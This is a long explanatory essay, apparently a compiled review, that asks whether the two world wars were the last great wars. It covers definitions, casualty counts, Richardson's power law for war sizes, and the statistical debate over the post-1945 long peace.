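# Whether the two world wars were the last great wars or a larger one lies ahead

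## What would count as another great war

The First World War (1914–1918) and the Second World War (1939–1945) were the deadliest wars between states in the last two centuries. In each, most of the great powers, the few states able to project military force far beyond their own region, fought one another on several continents and at sea. The great powers have not fought a general war since. Historians call the years after 1945 the long peace, though smaller wars have continued throughout. Scholars disagree about whether the absence of another great war reflects a lasting change or is only a long gap between two such wars.

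People disagree about whether another great war lies ahead partly because they mean different things by "great war". Suppose the United States and China fought at sea for a month and lost 20,000 sailors between them. That would be the first undisputed war between great powers since 1945, but it would not rank among the largest quarter of interstate wars since 1823. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) puts the cut-off for that group at 26,625 battle deaths. Whether such a war disproved a prediction of "no more great wars" would depend on whether "great" refers to the countries fighting or to the number killed.

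### Kinds of war

An interstate war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of states. The main historical dataset, the Correlates of War, includes such a war once it reaches 1,000 battle deaths. Sarkees, in *The COW Typology of War*, specifies that organised forces must fight on both sides, the deaths must fall within twelve months, and a state counts as a participant if it loses 100 people or puts 1,000 troops into active combat. The threshold is a convention, and Military Strategy Magazine's *How Sanguine Can We Be About Great Power War* points out that it excludes a conflict with 999 deaths, so a falling count of wars could hide a rising number of smaller ones. The threshold hardly matters for wars the size of 1914, but it matters a good deal for the claim that great powers no longer fight. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops killed one another over an island in the Ussuri river,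 when both states had nuclear weapons, but the clash was too small to enter the dataset as a war.

Scholars also apply the term "great power" to very different lists of states. Mearsheimer (2025) holds that the United States was the only great power from 1991 until about 2017, by which time China and Russia had become strong enough to join it. *Theories of General War*, a 1980s article by the political scientist Jack Levy, has a longer list that includes Britain, France, West Germany and, from 1949, China. *Military Strategy Magazine* requires only substantial forces and the ability to lead or decisively influence a coalition, and it counts nine great powers: China, France, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

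The choice of list settles some questions before anyone looks at the evidence. Mearsheimer's list had only one great power for about 26 years, so a great-power war was impossible during that time. Under the magazine's list, any American war with Iran would be a great-power war. All three lists now include the United States, China and Russia, so a war between any two of them would count under every list.

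A great-power war is a war in which great powers fight each other directly. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, requires at least one great power on each side, whatever the war's size. A small war between two great powers would therefore qualify, but Russia's war in Ukraine since 2022 does not, because only one great power is fighting in it.

The Korean War is hard to classify. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from late 1950 to 1953, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers died. Whether this was a great-power war depends on whether China was a great power in 1950. Levy lists it as one from 1949 in his older article. In a later chapter, he writes that there has arguably been no great-power war since 1945, but adds in a note that Korea would count if China were classified as a great power by then. China could fight in a neighboring country but could not have sent an army to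 another continent, so it probably doesn't qualify as a great power under the definition used here.

The Korean War stayed limited, although a Gallup poll in December 1950 found that more than half of Americans believed the Third World War had already begun. The fighting remained on and around the peninsula, President Truman dismissed the general who wanted to carry it into China, and America's position in the world was much the same at the end as at the start. Levy makes this last point in arguing that Korea does not belong with the wars that remade the international system.

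It seems better to count only wars in which great powers fight each other directly, and to call the Cold War a rivalry. From the late 1940s to 1991, two great powers competed on every inhabited continent without open war between their armies. In 2004 the commentator Norman Podhoretz proposed calling the Cold War the Third World War. *Military Strategy Magazine* leaves some room for that usage, since it allows that a great-power conflict could play out through proxies. But if arming the other side's enemy counts as great-power war, then such war never stopped after 1945, and there is no long peace to explain.

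A world war is a great-power war fought in several regions, with fronts that affect one another. The Seven Years' War (1756–1763) fits this definition, although people usually reserve the name for the wars that began in 1914 and 1939. The British and French fought in Europe, North America, West Africa and India, and Levy finds that every great power of the day took part. The fighting on one front also affected the others. William Pitt, who directed the British war effort, boasted that he had conquered America in Germany, meaning that the French armies busy in Europe could not defend Canada. Winston Churchill called the conflict the first world war.

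The Napoleonic Wars (1803–1815) are harder to classify. By Levy's figures, they and the French Revolutionary Wars before them killed roughly 2.4 million people, and every European great power fought in them at some point. The large campaigns took place in Europe, but Britain's war at sea and in the colonies affected Napoleon's fortunes on land, which is enough to meet the definition. Someone who weighted each region by the number of troops in it might still exclude these wars.

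Other writers define a general war by how many states fight in it. Levy collects several such tests. The historian Geoffrey Blainey required eight states, at least four of them major, while the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum required all the major states. Today, Mandelbaum's test would oddly exclude a war between the United States and China if Russia stayed out, however many people it killed.

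The remaining category is planetary-scale war, meaning a war whose deaths and damage would exceed those of the Second World War and affect most of humanity. The second condition is needed because a war can be terrible and still local. The MIT Press Reader's *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History* notes that conflicts with more than a million dead can go on for decades without noticeably affecting at least 98 percent of humanity. No past war qualifies as planetary-scale, because the definition requires one worse than the Second World War.

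### How large the two world wars were

To use that bar one has to know where it is, and the answer depends heavily on who counts as a victim.

Battle deaths are people killed in the fighting itself, excluding deaths from famine, disease or massacre. The Correlates of War figures come close to this definition. As Sarkees explains, they leave out civilians but include soldiers who died of disease in the war theatre, because most armies did not record those deaths separately. The dataset lists 16,634,907 battle deaths for the Second World War, a figure that is reliable to the nearest million at best. Sarkees warns that one source may report two or three times as many deaths as another for the same war, and that governments have reasons to hide or inflate losses.

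For the First World War, PBS's *Historian Fact Sheet* lists battle deaths by country, from 1,773,700 for Germany and 1,700,000 for Russia down to 87,500 for Bulgaria. The nine entries total about 8.1 million and omit some smaller combatants. The list also includes some deaths outside battle. Its American entry, 116,500, matches the usual total for all American service deaths in the war, more than half of which came from disease and accidents. For the Second World War, the sheet gives 7.5 million for the Soviet Union, 3.5 million for Germany and 2.2 million for China. Its seven entries other than the United States total 15 million, reasonably close to the Correlates of War total.

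Gapminder's *Deaths in wars* uses a figure of 65 million for total deaths in the Second World War, including deaths outside battle. Mark Piesing, writing for the History channel's website, reports historians' estimates that 14 to 20 million Chinese died between 1937 and 1945, compared with the 2.2 million battle deaths given above for China. Many died from bombing, mass killing, famine, disease and forced labour. A count that begins with the German invasion of Poland in 1939 leaves out the first two years of the war in China. The usual estimates of total deaths in the First World War range from about 15 to 20 million, excluding the influenza pandemic of 1918.

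The Second World War killed about twice as many people in battle as the First, and three to four times as many in total. In the Second, roughly three other people died for every soldier killed in battle, so counting only battle deaths misses most of what made it the worst war on record.

The remaining adjustment is for population. The world had about 1.8 billion people in 1914, 2.3 billion in 1939 and 8.3 billion in 2026. Dividing a past war's deaths by the world population at the time and multiplying by today's population gives the equivalent number of deaths now. For all deaths in the Second World War, this is 65 million ÷ 2.3 billion × 8.3 billion, or about 235 million.

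| War and measure | Deaths | Share of world population then | Same share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, battle deaths | 8.1 million | 0.45% | 37 million |
| First World War, all deaths | 15–20 million | 0.8–1.1% | 69–92 million |
| Second World War, battle deaths | 16.6 million | 0.72% | 60 million |
| Second World War, all deaths | 65 million | 2.8% | 235 million |

This adjustment is disputed. Clauset argues against it when the aim is to find out whether war itself has changed. Dividing by world population assumes that every person on Earth adds equally to the violence of every war, which would mean that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. And because population has grown so fast, the division will nearly always produce an apparent decline, even if wars stay the same size. He grants that shares have other uses. For example, the share is a better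 measure of how hard a war would hit humanity as a whole.

Whether a war counts as larger can depend on whether it is measured by the number of deaths or by the share of humanity killed. A war that killed 100 million people today would have the highest death toll in history, but it would kill 1.2 percent of humanity, less than half the share that died in the Second World War. The definition of a planetary-scale war uses the absolute number, because a death matters just as much in a more crowded world. The threshold is therefore about 65 million deaths from all causes. A reader who prefers shares can reasonably object to calling a war "larger" if it kills between 65 million and 235 million people.

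### Three claims in one question

With the numbers in place, the question of whether the world wars were the last great wars turns out to contain at least three separate claims:

- No great-power war will happen again.
- No war as large as the world wars will happen again, taking the First, at some 15 million deaths, as the lower limit.
- No war larger than the Second World War will happen.

Someone can believe that no war will ever be larger than the Second World War and still expect great powers to fight, if they think the powers would stop in time, as the armies in Korea did. Levy's count of past wars gives this view some support. He lists 64 wars between great powers over five centuries, and only ten meet his conditions for a general war, which include the participation of at least about half the great powers and a high number of deaths relative to Europe's population. *Military Strategy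 Magazine* criticizes much of the research on the disappearance of major war for treating reasons why a world war will not happen as reasons why great powers will not fight at all.

One can also expect a war on the scale of 1914 and deny that a larger one will come. Two great powers might, for instance, fight for years with conventional weapons while fear of nuclear retaliation kept them from going further. Someone who thinks such restraint would fail within days would give the two kinds of war nearly the same probability, because they would expect almost any great-power war to become the largest ever.

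The chance of a great-power war larger than the Second World War is the chance that great powers fight, multiplied by the chance that a war between them, once started, grows that large. A single development can lower one of these chances and raise the other. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a weapon cuts the chance of a great-power war this century from 40 to 20 percent but raises the chance that such a war outgrows the Second World War from 10 to 30 percent. Great-power war would be less likely, but the chance of one larger than the Second World War would rise from 4 to 6 percent.

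A world without great-power wars would be safe from larger wars only if no one but the great powers could fight on that scale. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but of the three lists above, only the magazine's includes India, and none includes Pakistan. A war between humanity and an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system able to do most human work and pursue long-term plans, would not be an interstate war, but it might still affect everyone.

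All three claims also lack a time frame, and "never again" is much harder to defend than "not this century". If a war has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking out each year until it does, it has a 39 percent chance of breaking out within a century and a 92 percent chance within five centuries.

The historical record does not settle the question. Levy reports that over five centuries great-power wars became rarer while the severity of war rose, so the two trends point in opposite directions for the worst case. He counts only three great-power wars in the twentieth century, or five on a generous reading, which leaves few cases to learn from. Clauset observes that researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether war is declining, depending on which conflicts they chose, what they measured and what they counted as a change. Levy also notes that the Cold War division of the world between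 two powers coincided with the existence of nuclear weapons, so it is very hard to tell from those decades alone which one kept the two sides from fighting.

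## How large a war can become

There have been too few great-power wars to show directly how bad another one could be. Researchers can instead study interstate wars of every size and ask whether the many small ones are a guide to the few large ones. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson tried this in the 1940s, and most later work on the size of wars builds on his findings.

### Richardson's law

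Richardson thought that the interstate wars of 1820 to 1945 broke out at random, with the same chance of a new war each year no matter how long ago the last one had started. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. He also thought that the sizes of wars followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme sizes are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. This second claim is now known as Richardson's law.

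Clauset shows how strange a power law is by imagining that Americans' heights followed one. If their average height stayed at about 1.7 metres, 180 million of them would stand 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would meet long runs of tiny people, then a giant who raised the average of everyone measured so far.

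Richardson had patchy data and no rigorous way to test his claims, so Clauset repeated his analysis with the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War dataset that began between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of up to 18 years. For each claim, Clauset fitted a model to the wars, generated many artificial records from it, and calculated the share of them that fit the model worse than the real record did. The share was 78 percent for sizes and 13 percent for timing. Researchers usually reject a model in this kind of test if the share is below 10 percent, so random timing passed by a small margin and is the less certain claim.

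The apparent randomness of when wars break out also seems to hold only for the world as a whole. In *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts within each pair of states from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law of their own. A pair of states may clash several times in quick succession and then not again for generations. Adding together many such pairs can still produce outbreaks that look random worldwide.

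### Working with the curve

Under a power law, the chance that a war reaches a given size is

P(X ≥ x) = (x/xmin)^−(α−1)

where x is a number of battle deaths, xmin is the size at which the power law starts to hold, and α determines how quickly large wars become rare. A lower α means more very large wars. Clauset estimates α at 1.53, give or take 0.07, and xmin at 7,061 battle deaths. That leaves 51 of the 95 wars, since the smaller ones follow a slightly different curve. Richardson had arrived at nearly the same exponent with far worse data. According to Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, he put it at about 1.5 for wars and about 2.4 for quarrels with fewer than 1,000 dead, down to single murders.

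The chance that a war doubles in size is the formula's value at double the original size divided by its value at the original size. Everything cancels except 2^−0.53, which is about 0.69. So about 69 percent of the wars that kill 10,000 soldiers end up killing at least 20,000, and the formula gives the same 69 percent for going from 10 million to 20 million. The chance of growing at least tenfold is 30 percent from any starting size. These chances stay constant because the formula is a power law, whereas under a bell curve they would fall sharply as wars got larger.

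The pattern therefore allows for a war larger than the Second World War, which caused 16.6 million battle deaths. If another war reached that size, the formula would give it a 69 percent chance of going on to 33 million. The Second World War was not unusually large by this standard either, because when 51 wars are drawn at random from Clauset's curve, the largest exceeds 24 million battle deaths half the time.

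Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance per century of at least one war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A crude count gives 42 percent, based on one war in 95 being that large and about 52 new wars a century. Using the smooth curve instead of the count gives 37 percent.

### A war with a billion battle deaths

The same curve can be used to estimate the chance of wars far larger than any on record. Nautilus' *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile* reports Clauset's estimate of the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths, about one in eight people now alive. The median wait is 1,339 years, with a 5 percent chance that the war comes within 400 years and a 95 percent chance that it comes within 11,000.

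The median can be checked with simple arithmetic. Wars of at least 7,061 battle deaths have occurred about 28 times a century, and the formula implies that 0.19 percent of them would reach a billion battle deaths. The annual hazard, the probability that a war that large happens in a given year if none has happened before, is therefore about 1 in 1,900. At that rate, the probability that one has happened passes one half after about 1,320 years.

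The range is harder to interpret. If such a war is equally likely every year and the median wait is 1,339 years, the chance of one within 400 years is about 19 percent, not 5. The reported range probably shows how much the expected wait varies across plausible versions of the curve, and leaves out the randomness in when a war starts.

All of this assumes that the process that produces wars stays the same for more than a thousand years, and that the years since 1945 brought no lasting change. Clauset found no sign of such a change but could not rule out a modest one. He told Nautilus that he meant the billion-death figure to probe the assumption of no change, and that nobody should treat it as a prediction. Extending the curve into the past implies that a war of this size had a fair chance of happening at some point in human history. None did, so Clauset infers that the process must have been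 different at some point before 1823. But the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800, too few for such a war, which weakens his inference.

### Allowing for the size of the population

If extrapolated far enough, the formula gives some chance of a war that kills more people than exist. It also implies that wars have no finite average size, as is the case whenever α is below 2. The average keeps rising as the record gets longer, because eventually a new war kills more people than all the earlier ones combined.

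Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, proposed a correction. They collected 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 dead, and counted civilians as well as soldiers. The list includes civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships. They scaled each death toll to the world population of 2015, 7.2 billion, and then replaced each scaled toll y with a new number z:

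z = L − H × log((H − y)/(H − L))

where H is the world population, L is the smallest toll under study and log is the natural logarithm. For ordinary wars the change is negligible. The Second World War, with 73 million dead in their data, scales to 228 million and becomes 231 million. A war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, and one that killed 99 percent would become 33 billion. The new numbers have no upper limit, so an unbounded heavy-tailed curve can describe them without contradiction. Cirillo and Taleb fitted one, reversed the transformation, and calculated an average that respects the size of the population.

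For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the plain average of the record is 17.7 million, and the corrected average, called the shadow mean, is 36.9 million. The shadow mean is 2.9 times the plain average for conflicts above 50,000 deaths and 1.9 times for those above a million.

Plain averages come out too low because the rarest wars contribute a lot to the true average and are usually missing from the record. Suppose that one conflict in a thousand kills a billion people. Such conflicts alone would add a million deaths to the true average per conflict. Yet a record of 331 conflicts, the number Cirillo and Taleb use in their main fit to the unscaled data, would have a 72 percent chance of containing none of them.

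The size of the correction is much less certain than the reason for it. In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) examined the same transformation for epidemics, whose death tolls have almost the same exponent as those of wars. He calls it ad hoc because many other formulas would also keep deaths below the world population, and each gives a different average. The formulas he tried gave averages for large epidemics ranging from 2.7 million to 30 million deaths, so some corrected averages were lower than the plain average of the record, 14 million. The available data cannot show which formula is right, because the formulas differ only at sizes that no epidemic has reached.

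Corral also found that the Cirillo–Taleb formula concentrates probability on epidemics that kill nearly everyone. It does the same with wars. Among conflicts that kill more than 145,000 people, the unbounded curve with Cirillo and Taleb's fitted values gives about 1 in 550 a death toll larger than the Earth's population. Reversing the transformation moves these wars to between 4.5 billion deaths and extinction, and they then account for about a third of the shadow mean. Anyone who doubts that a war could kill most of humanity therefore has reason to prefer a shadow mean below 36.9 million.

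### How small wars become large ones

The 69 percent chance of doubling describes how wars turn out but does not explain how they get there. In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argues that leaders keep escalating because they hate to lose, and that each step can look reasonable and even reversible at the time. In his view, the largest wars have the same kinds of causes as other wars and grew so large because neither side stopped.

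The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports Braumoeller's estimate from Correlates of War data. If states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 percent chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1 percent of the world's population. At the time, that meant at least 70 million battle deaths, more than four times as many as in the Second World War. Extending Clauset's curve to 70 million battle deaths gives an 18.5 percent chance over 50 wars. The similar results are reassuring about the arithmetic, although both men used data on the same wars.

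Braumoeller also finds that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has a 2 percent chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War, and a 1 percent chance of surpassing every international war of the last two centuries. Over 50 such wars, the chance that at least one would surpass them all is about 39 percent. He also gives such a war an even chance of being as devastating as the Iraq war of 1990, which killed 20,000 to 35,000 fighters. But the median interstate war since 1823 killed only 7,900, so "devastating" presumably refers to deaths relative to population.

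Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, point out that a war can become large only by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time, or becoming more intense as it goes on. They compared battle deaths in successive years of the wars fought between 1946 and 2008. Length mattered little, and the largest wars did not usually start out intense, which leaves escalation as the main explanation. In each additional year of war, the yearly death toll had about a 10 percent chance of doubling and a 1 percent chance of growing tenfold or more. Drops of the same size were about equally likely.

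Civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very large. Clauset and colleagues find no such tendency in large interstate wars, and suggest that states can keep fighting because they can tax, conscript and bring in allies. If so, wars between states lack the constraint that keeps most civil wars from becoming enormous.

The evidence on interstate wars is thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts, none of them a world war. To reproduce the sizes of wars since 1823, the researchers borrowed the pattern of changes from civil wars, started their simulated wars 20 times larger, and let them escalate twice as fast. The simulated sizes matched the real ones well, but the researchers chose the starting size and escalation speed to get that match. The simulation shows that escalation could have produced the world wars, but not that it did.

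### How much weight the numbers can bear

Every estimate for the largest wars depends on very few cases. Only one war since 1823 killed 16 million people in battle. By the usual 95 percent standard, one such war in 181 years, taken alone, is compatible with a true chance of anywhere from 1 to 95 percent per century. Fitting a curve narrows this range because the 50 smaller wars help fix the curve's slope, but only if they follow the same curve as the largest war.

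Small differences in slope make a large difference for the largest wars. The table below applies the formula to four values of α and keeps everything else in Clauset's fit the same. The values 1.46 and 1.60 are the ends of his margin of error, and 1.70 is the top of the range that *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives for earlier studies, including Braumoeller's.

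| α | Chance that a war doubles | Chance per century of a war with 16.6 million battle deaths | Median wait for a billion battle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 | 73% | 55% | 580 years |
| 1.53 | 69% | 37% | 1,320 years |
| 1.60 | 66% | 23% | 3,040 years |
| 1.70 | 62% | 12% | 9,950 years |

Other data do not settle which row of the table is right. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports 1.54 for a dataset of conflicts since 1946 and 1.63 for the Correlates of War with civil and colonial wars included. The chance of matching the Second World War varies nearly fivefold across the table, but the chance of doubling hardly changes, so the claim that the Second World War is not an upper limit still holds.

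More seriously, the formula treats all wars alike. El Salvador and Honduras had about six million people between them when they fought a short war in 1969, so its death toll could not have kept doubling until it reached 16 million. The 69 percent is an average over wars that could grow to very different sizes, so it probably overstates the danger of a war between small states and understates the danger of a war between great powers.

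Even for great powers, the curve must bend down somewhere, because armies and populations are finite. *Can a war cause human extinction*, a forum post that disputes such extrapolations, says that Braumoeller's curve gives any single war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion combatants. That would require everyone on Earth to be a soldier and die in battle. The curve must therefore bend down before that point, but no past war was large enough to show where. The estimate for a war of 30 million battle deaths goes only modestly beyond the record, while the estimate for a billion comes mostly from the formula.

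Disputed death tolls affect the estimated power-law exponent less than one might expect. Fagan and colleagues collect figures for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China that range from 10 million to 70 million dead. Cirillo and Taleb note that some of the population loss historians infer from tax records for the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion may reflect only a loss of tax collectors. But when they redrew each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, the exponent barely changed. Randomly deleting up to a tenth of the large conflicts made little difference either. A power law depends on orders of magnitude, so a 50 percent error in one war's toll hardly affects it. These tests would not detect errors that all run in one direction, as they would if chroniclers routinely inflated the tolls of ancient wars.

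The size of the largest wars also depends on what counts as one war. Historians speak of the Mongol invasions as a single event, though they lasted for generations. Cirillo and Taleb warn that such labels create huge wars that never took place as single wars. Fagan and colleagues ask whether the two world wars were active phases of one conflict. Merging them would give a single war with about 25 million battle deaths, 50% more than the largest war now on record.

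The choice between counting battle deaths and counting all deaths matters more for judging how bad a war could be. Clauset leaves out civilians because the ratio of civilian to military deaths differs from war to war, and he wants a consistent measure over 200 years. This makes sense for testing whether war has changed, but judging the danger to humanity requires total deaths, which his curve does not estimate. If a future war had the Second World War's ratio of about four total deaths per battle death, it would pass the 65 million mark for a planetary-scale war at around 16.6 million battle deaths, and Clauset's 43 percent chance per century would roughly apply. A nuclear war could kill far more civilians per soldier, especially if famine followed, so its total could be enormous even with few battle deaths.

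Scaling deaths by world population also shortens the average interval between the largest wars. Using raw counts, Cirillo and Taleb find an average of 346 years between conflicts with at least 50 million dead from all causes. With scaled counts, the average is 104 years. Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* defends the scaling as appropriate, and it corrects for the fact that no ancient war could have killed 50 million people as easily as a modern one. But it also raises the estimated toll of China's third-century Three Kingdoms wars from 38 million dead to more than 1.3 billion. Clauset's objection to dividing by world population also applies to the 104-year interval.

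## Whether the risk of great-power war has fallen since 1945

Every estimate in the previous section assumes that the process producing wars stayed the same after 1945, but many scholars think it changed. The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the period its name in a 1986 article, "The Long Peace". *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, points out that Gaddis did not mean war had stopped, since his article acknowledges a vast build-up of weapons and a series of devastating limited wars. Gaddis was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war through many crises that might have started one in an earlier age. The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen greatly over the centuries.

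The rival view is that the world has been lucky. If the sizes of wars follow a power law, long stretches without an enormous war are normal even if the danger never changes. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports that Braumoeller took this view of war in general and concluded that its apparent decline is a statistical anomaly.

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that far fewer people have died in battle since 1945 than in the decades before. They disagree about whether the underlying risk of great-power war fell too, since the same decline in deaths could result from a lower risk or from luck.

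Spagat and colleagues cite the historian Azar Gat, who counts two earlier long peaces among the great powers of the nineteenth century. Historians usually date them from 1815 to 1854 and from 1871 to 1914. Both were shorter than the peace since 1945, and the second ended in the First World War. Gat nevertheless thinks that war has been declining for centuries.

### How often chance would produce such a peace

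Clauset asked how often a record of wars like the real one would occur if the underlying risk of war had never changed. He counted a war as large if its battle deaths put it in the top quarter of wars since 1823. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

For his simulation, Clauset kept the real starting years of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. Sizes could repeat, so a simulated history might contain three wars as large as the Second World War, or none. The risk of a large war is constant in these histories, so any quiet spell is due to chance. About 62 percent of the histories contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, and about 11 percent contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939. By this test, chance alone could easily have produced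 the long peace.

The 62 percent is the chance that such a stretch occurs somewhere in 181 years. The chance that it occurs in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003 is lower. At the average rate since 1823, about 8.5 large wars would be expected to begin in those years, and under a Poisson process the chance of five or fewer is about 15 percent.

The answer also depends on which earlier years are the baseline. At the rate for 1823 to 1939, which includes both world wars, the chance of five or fewer large wars is only 5 percent. At the rate for 1823 to 1913, when just nine large wars began in 91 years, the chance is 39 percent. So the decades after 1939 were much quieter than the era of the world wars, but only slightly quieter than the years from 1823 to 1913.

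Clauset also estimated how long the postwar lull in large wars would have to last before luck became a poor explanation for it. He continued the simulations past 2003, with new wars starting at the historical rate, and extended the real record at its postwar rate. After about 100 more years, 95 percent of the simulated histories had more large wars than the extended record. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, reaching that threshold would have taken only a few decades less, and Russia's war in Ukraine has since ruled out that scenario.

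A test that can detect an improvement only after some 160 years of relative peace will miss many real improvements. Clauset accepts that 95 wars are a small sample, and concludes that any change in the risk after the Second World War cannot have been dramatic.

His test also covers interstate wars of all kinds. Few of the 95 were fought between great powers, so the risk of great-power war could have fallen a good deal without much effect on the total. Clauset suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, which would keep the worldwide count level.

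Over a longer period, great-power wars have clearly become rarer. Levy counts 64 over five centuries, or about 13 per century. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one would be about 1 in 30,000, though this overstates the evidence for a decline because wars come in clusters. But much of the fall happened before 1945, since Levy counts at most five great-power wars in the whole twentieth century.

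### Fewer wars, but not fewer huge ones

Spagat and colleagues think the Correlates of War data are a poor basis for this debate. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the dataset includes a war between states only if France or Britain recognised both sides as states at the time. It therefore lists no wars between states in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, and it shows China at peace until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. Leaving these wars out makes the nineteenth century look calmer than it was, which hides any later decline in war.

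They turned instead to Project Mars, a dataset by the political scientist Jason Lyall that covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths. Because it starts in 1800 and doesn't require both sides to be states, it includes the Napoleonic Wars and the American and Chinese civil wars. The researchers used the rate at which wars broke out from 1800 to 1950 to predict the number for 1951 to 2011. The table gives their results for all wars and for the larger half. The last row applies the same calculation to their count of wars with more than 100,000 killed in action.

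| Wars in Project Mars | Expected 1951–2011 at the earlier rate | Recorded 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 killed (the larger half) | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 killed | 4 | 4 |

If the rate of war had not changed, the chance of seeing 49 or fewer wars would be below 1 in 10,000. For the larger half of wars, the chance of seeing 28 or fewer would be about 3 percent. The largest wars did not become less frequent. There were ten in the 151 years up to 1950 and four in the 61 years after, or about one every 15 years in both periods.

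The trend here also depends on the baseline. Of the ten earlier wars with more than 100,000 killed, three began before 1900 and seven between 1900 and 1950. Such wars have therefore been about twice as frequent since 1950 as in the nineteenth century, but half as frequent as in the early twentieth.

Clauset and his critics disagree less than they seem to about the largest wars, which matter most for this question. Clauset studied the largest quarter of wars and found no clear change. Spagat and colleagues also found no good evidence of a slowdown in that quarter, and their strong evidence of one depends on including smaller wars. They add that their method would probably miss a slowdown among the largest wars. For the larger half of wars, it would fail more than half the time to detect a real fall of 30 percent.

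A fall in smaller wars could still reduce the risk of the largest ones. If every war has the same chance of escalating, 40 percent fewer wars means about 40 percent fewer chances for a world war to start. But the wars after 1950 escalated at least as often as earlier ones. Four of the 49 (8 percent) killed more than 100,000 people, compared with ten of the 203 before (5 percent). With so few huge wars, that difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that states have become better at keeping wars small.

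Counts of battle deaths may also exaggerate the decline. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that modern military medicine saves many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds, so a war can now be just as fierce with fewer deaths. Spagat and colleagues accept that this happens, at least in rich countries, but count the lives saved as part of the decline. They also point to an error that understates the decline. Battle deaths are meant to exclude most deaths from disease, which killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every American war before the Second World War. Neither point is much evidence of how likely great powers are to fight.

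### Deaths per person

The evidence for a decline becomes stronger when researchers divide battle deaths by world population. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) does this with revised figures for 1900 to 2002, and finds that the risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. Both world wars came in the first half of that period, so some decline after 1945 was almost inevitable. The average person became less likely to die in battle, but another world war could still be as likely as before.

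van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, used a longer record, with 570 interstate and civil wars between 1816 and 2007. He treated each year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible turning point and compared the share of wars above various sizes before and after it. With raw deaths, the probability of a decline, averaged over those sizes, peaked at 37 percent. With deaths per head of world population, it was highest for a turning point in 1947 and passed 66 percent, the level at which he is willing to call a decline likely.

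Spagat and van Weezel had found the same contrast in an earlier paper, where they found evidence of a shift towards smaller wars from 1950 only when they adjusted for population. In the Project Mars data, the adjustment also extends the evidence to much larger wars. The slowdown holds for wars with the equivalent of up to about 200,000 battle deaths today by a strict standard, and up to about 800,000 by a looser one.

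Spagat and colleagues defend the adjustment with an example from crime. In 2018 El Salvador had more than 16 times India's murder rate, although India had more than 12 times as many murders. Someone deciding where it is safer to live needs the rate. But a falling rate offers little reassurance if the number of dead stays high. This criticism led Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) to analyse the data with and without the adjustment in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, an early version of their 2020 paper.

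Clauset's objection to adjusting for population applies to all these results, since population growth alone would make wars of unchanged size appear to shrink. The adjustment does not affect the narrower question of whether great powers will fight again, because the outbreak of a war is one event regardless of world population.

### Choosing the year of the change

Some researchers find a change even when they use Clauset's dataset and raw death counts. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, searched the same 95 wars for the year in which the distribution of battle deaths most likely shifted, and found 1950. They estimate, with a very wide margin of error, that a quarter of wars killed more than 63,545 people in battle before the change and more than 14,943 after it.

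The date of the break is also uncertain. An earlier version of their analysis pointed to 1965. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports Cunen's view that that year was the clearest break in the data but was not "bomb-proof". Hjort later told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. He still saw a clear difference between the numbers killed before and after.

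The choice between 1945 and 1950 matters because of the Korean War, which killed between 540,000 and 720,000 soldiers by Lyall's figures. These studies date a war by the year it began, so the peaceful period includes Korea if it starts in 1945 but not if it starts after 1950. A researcher who chooses 1950 after looking at the list of wars makes the period look more peaceful by excluding one of its largest wars.

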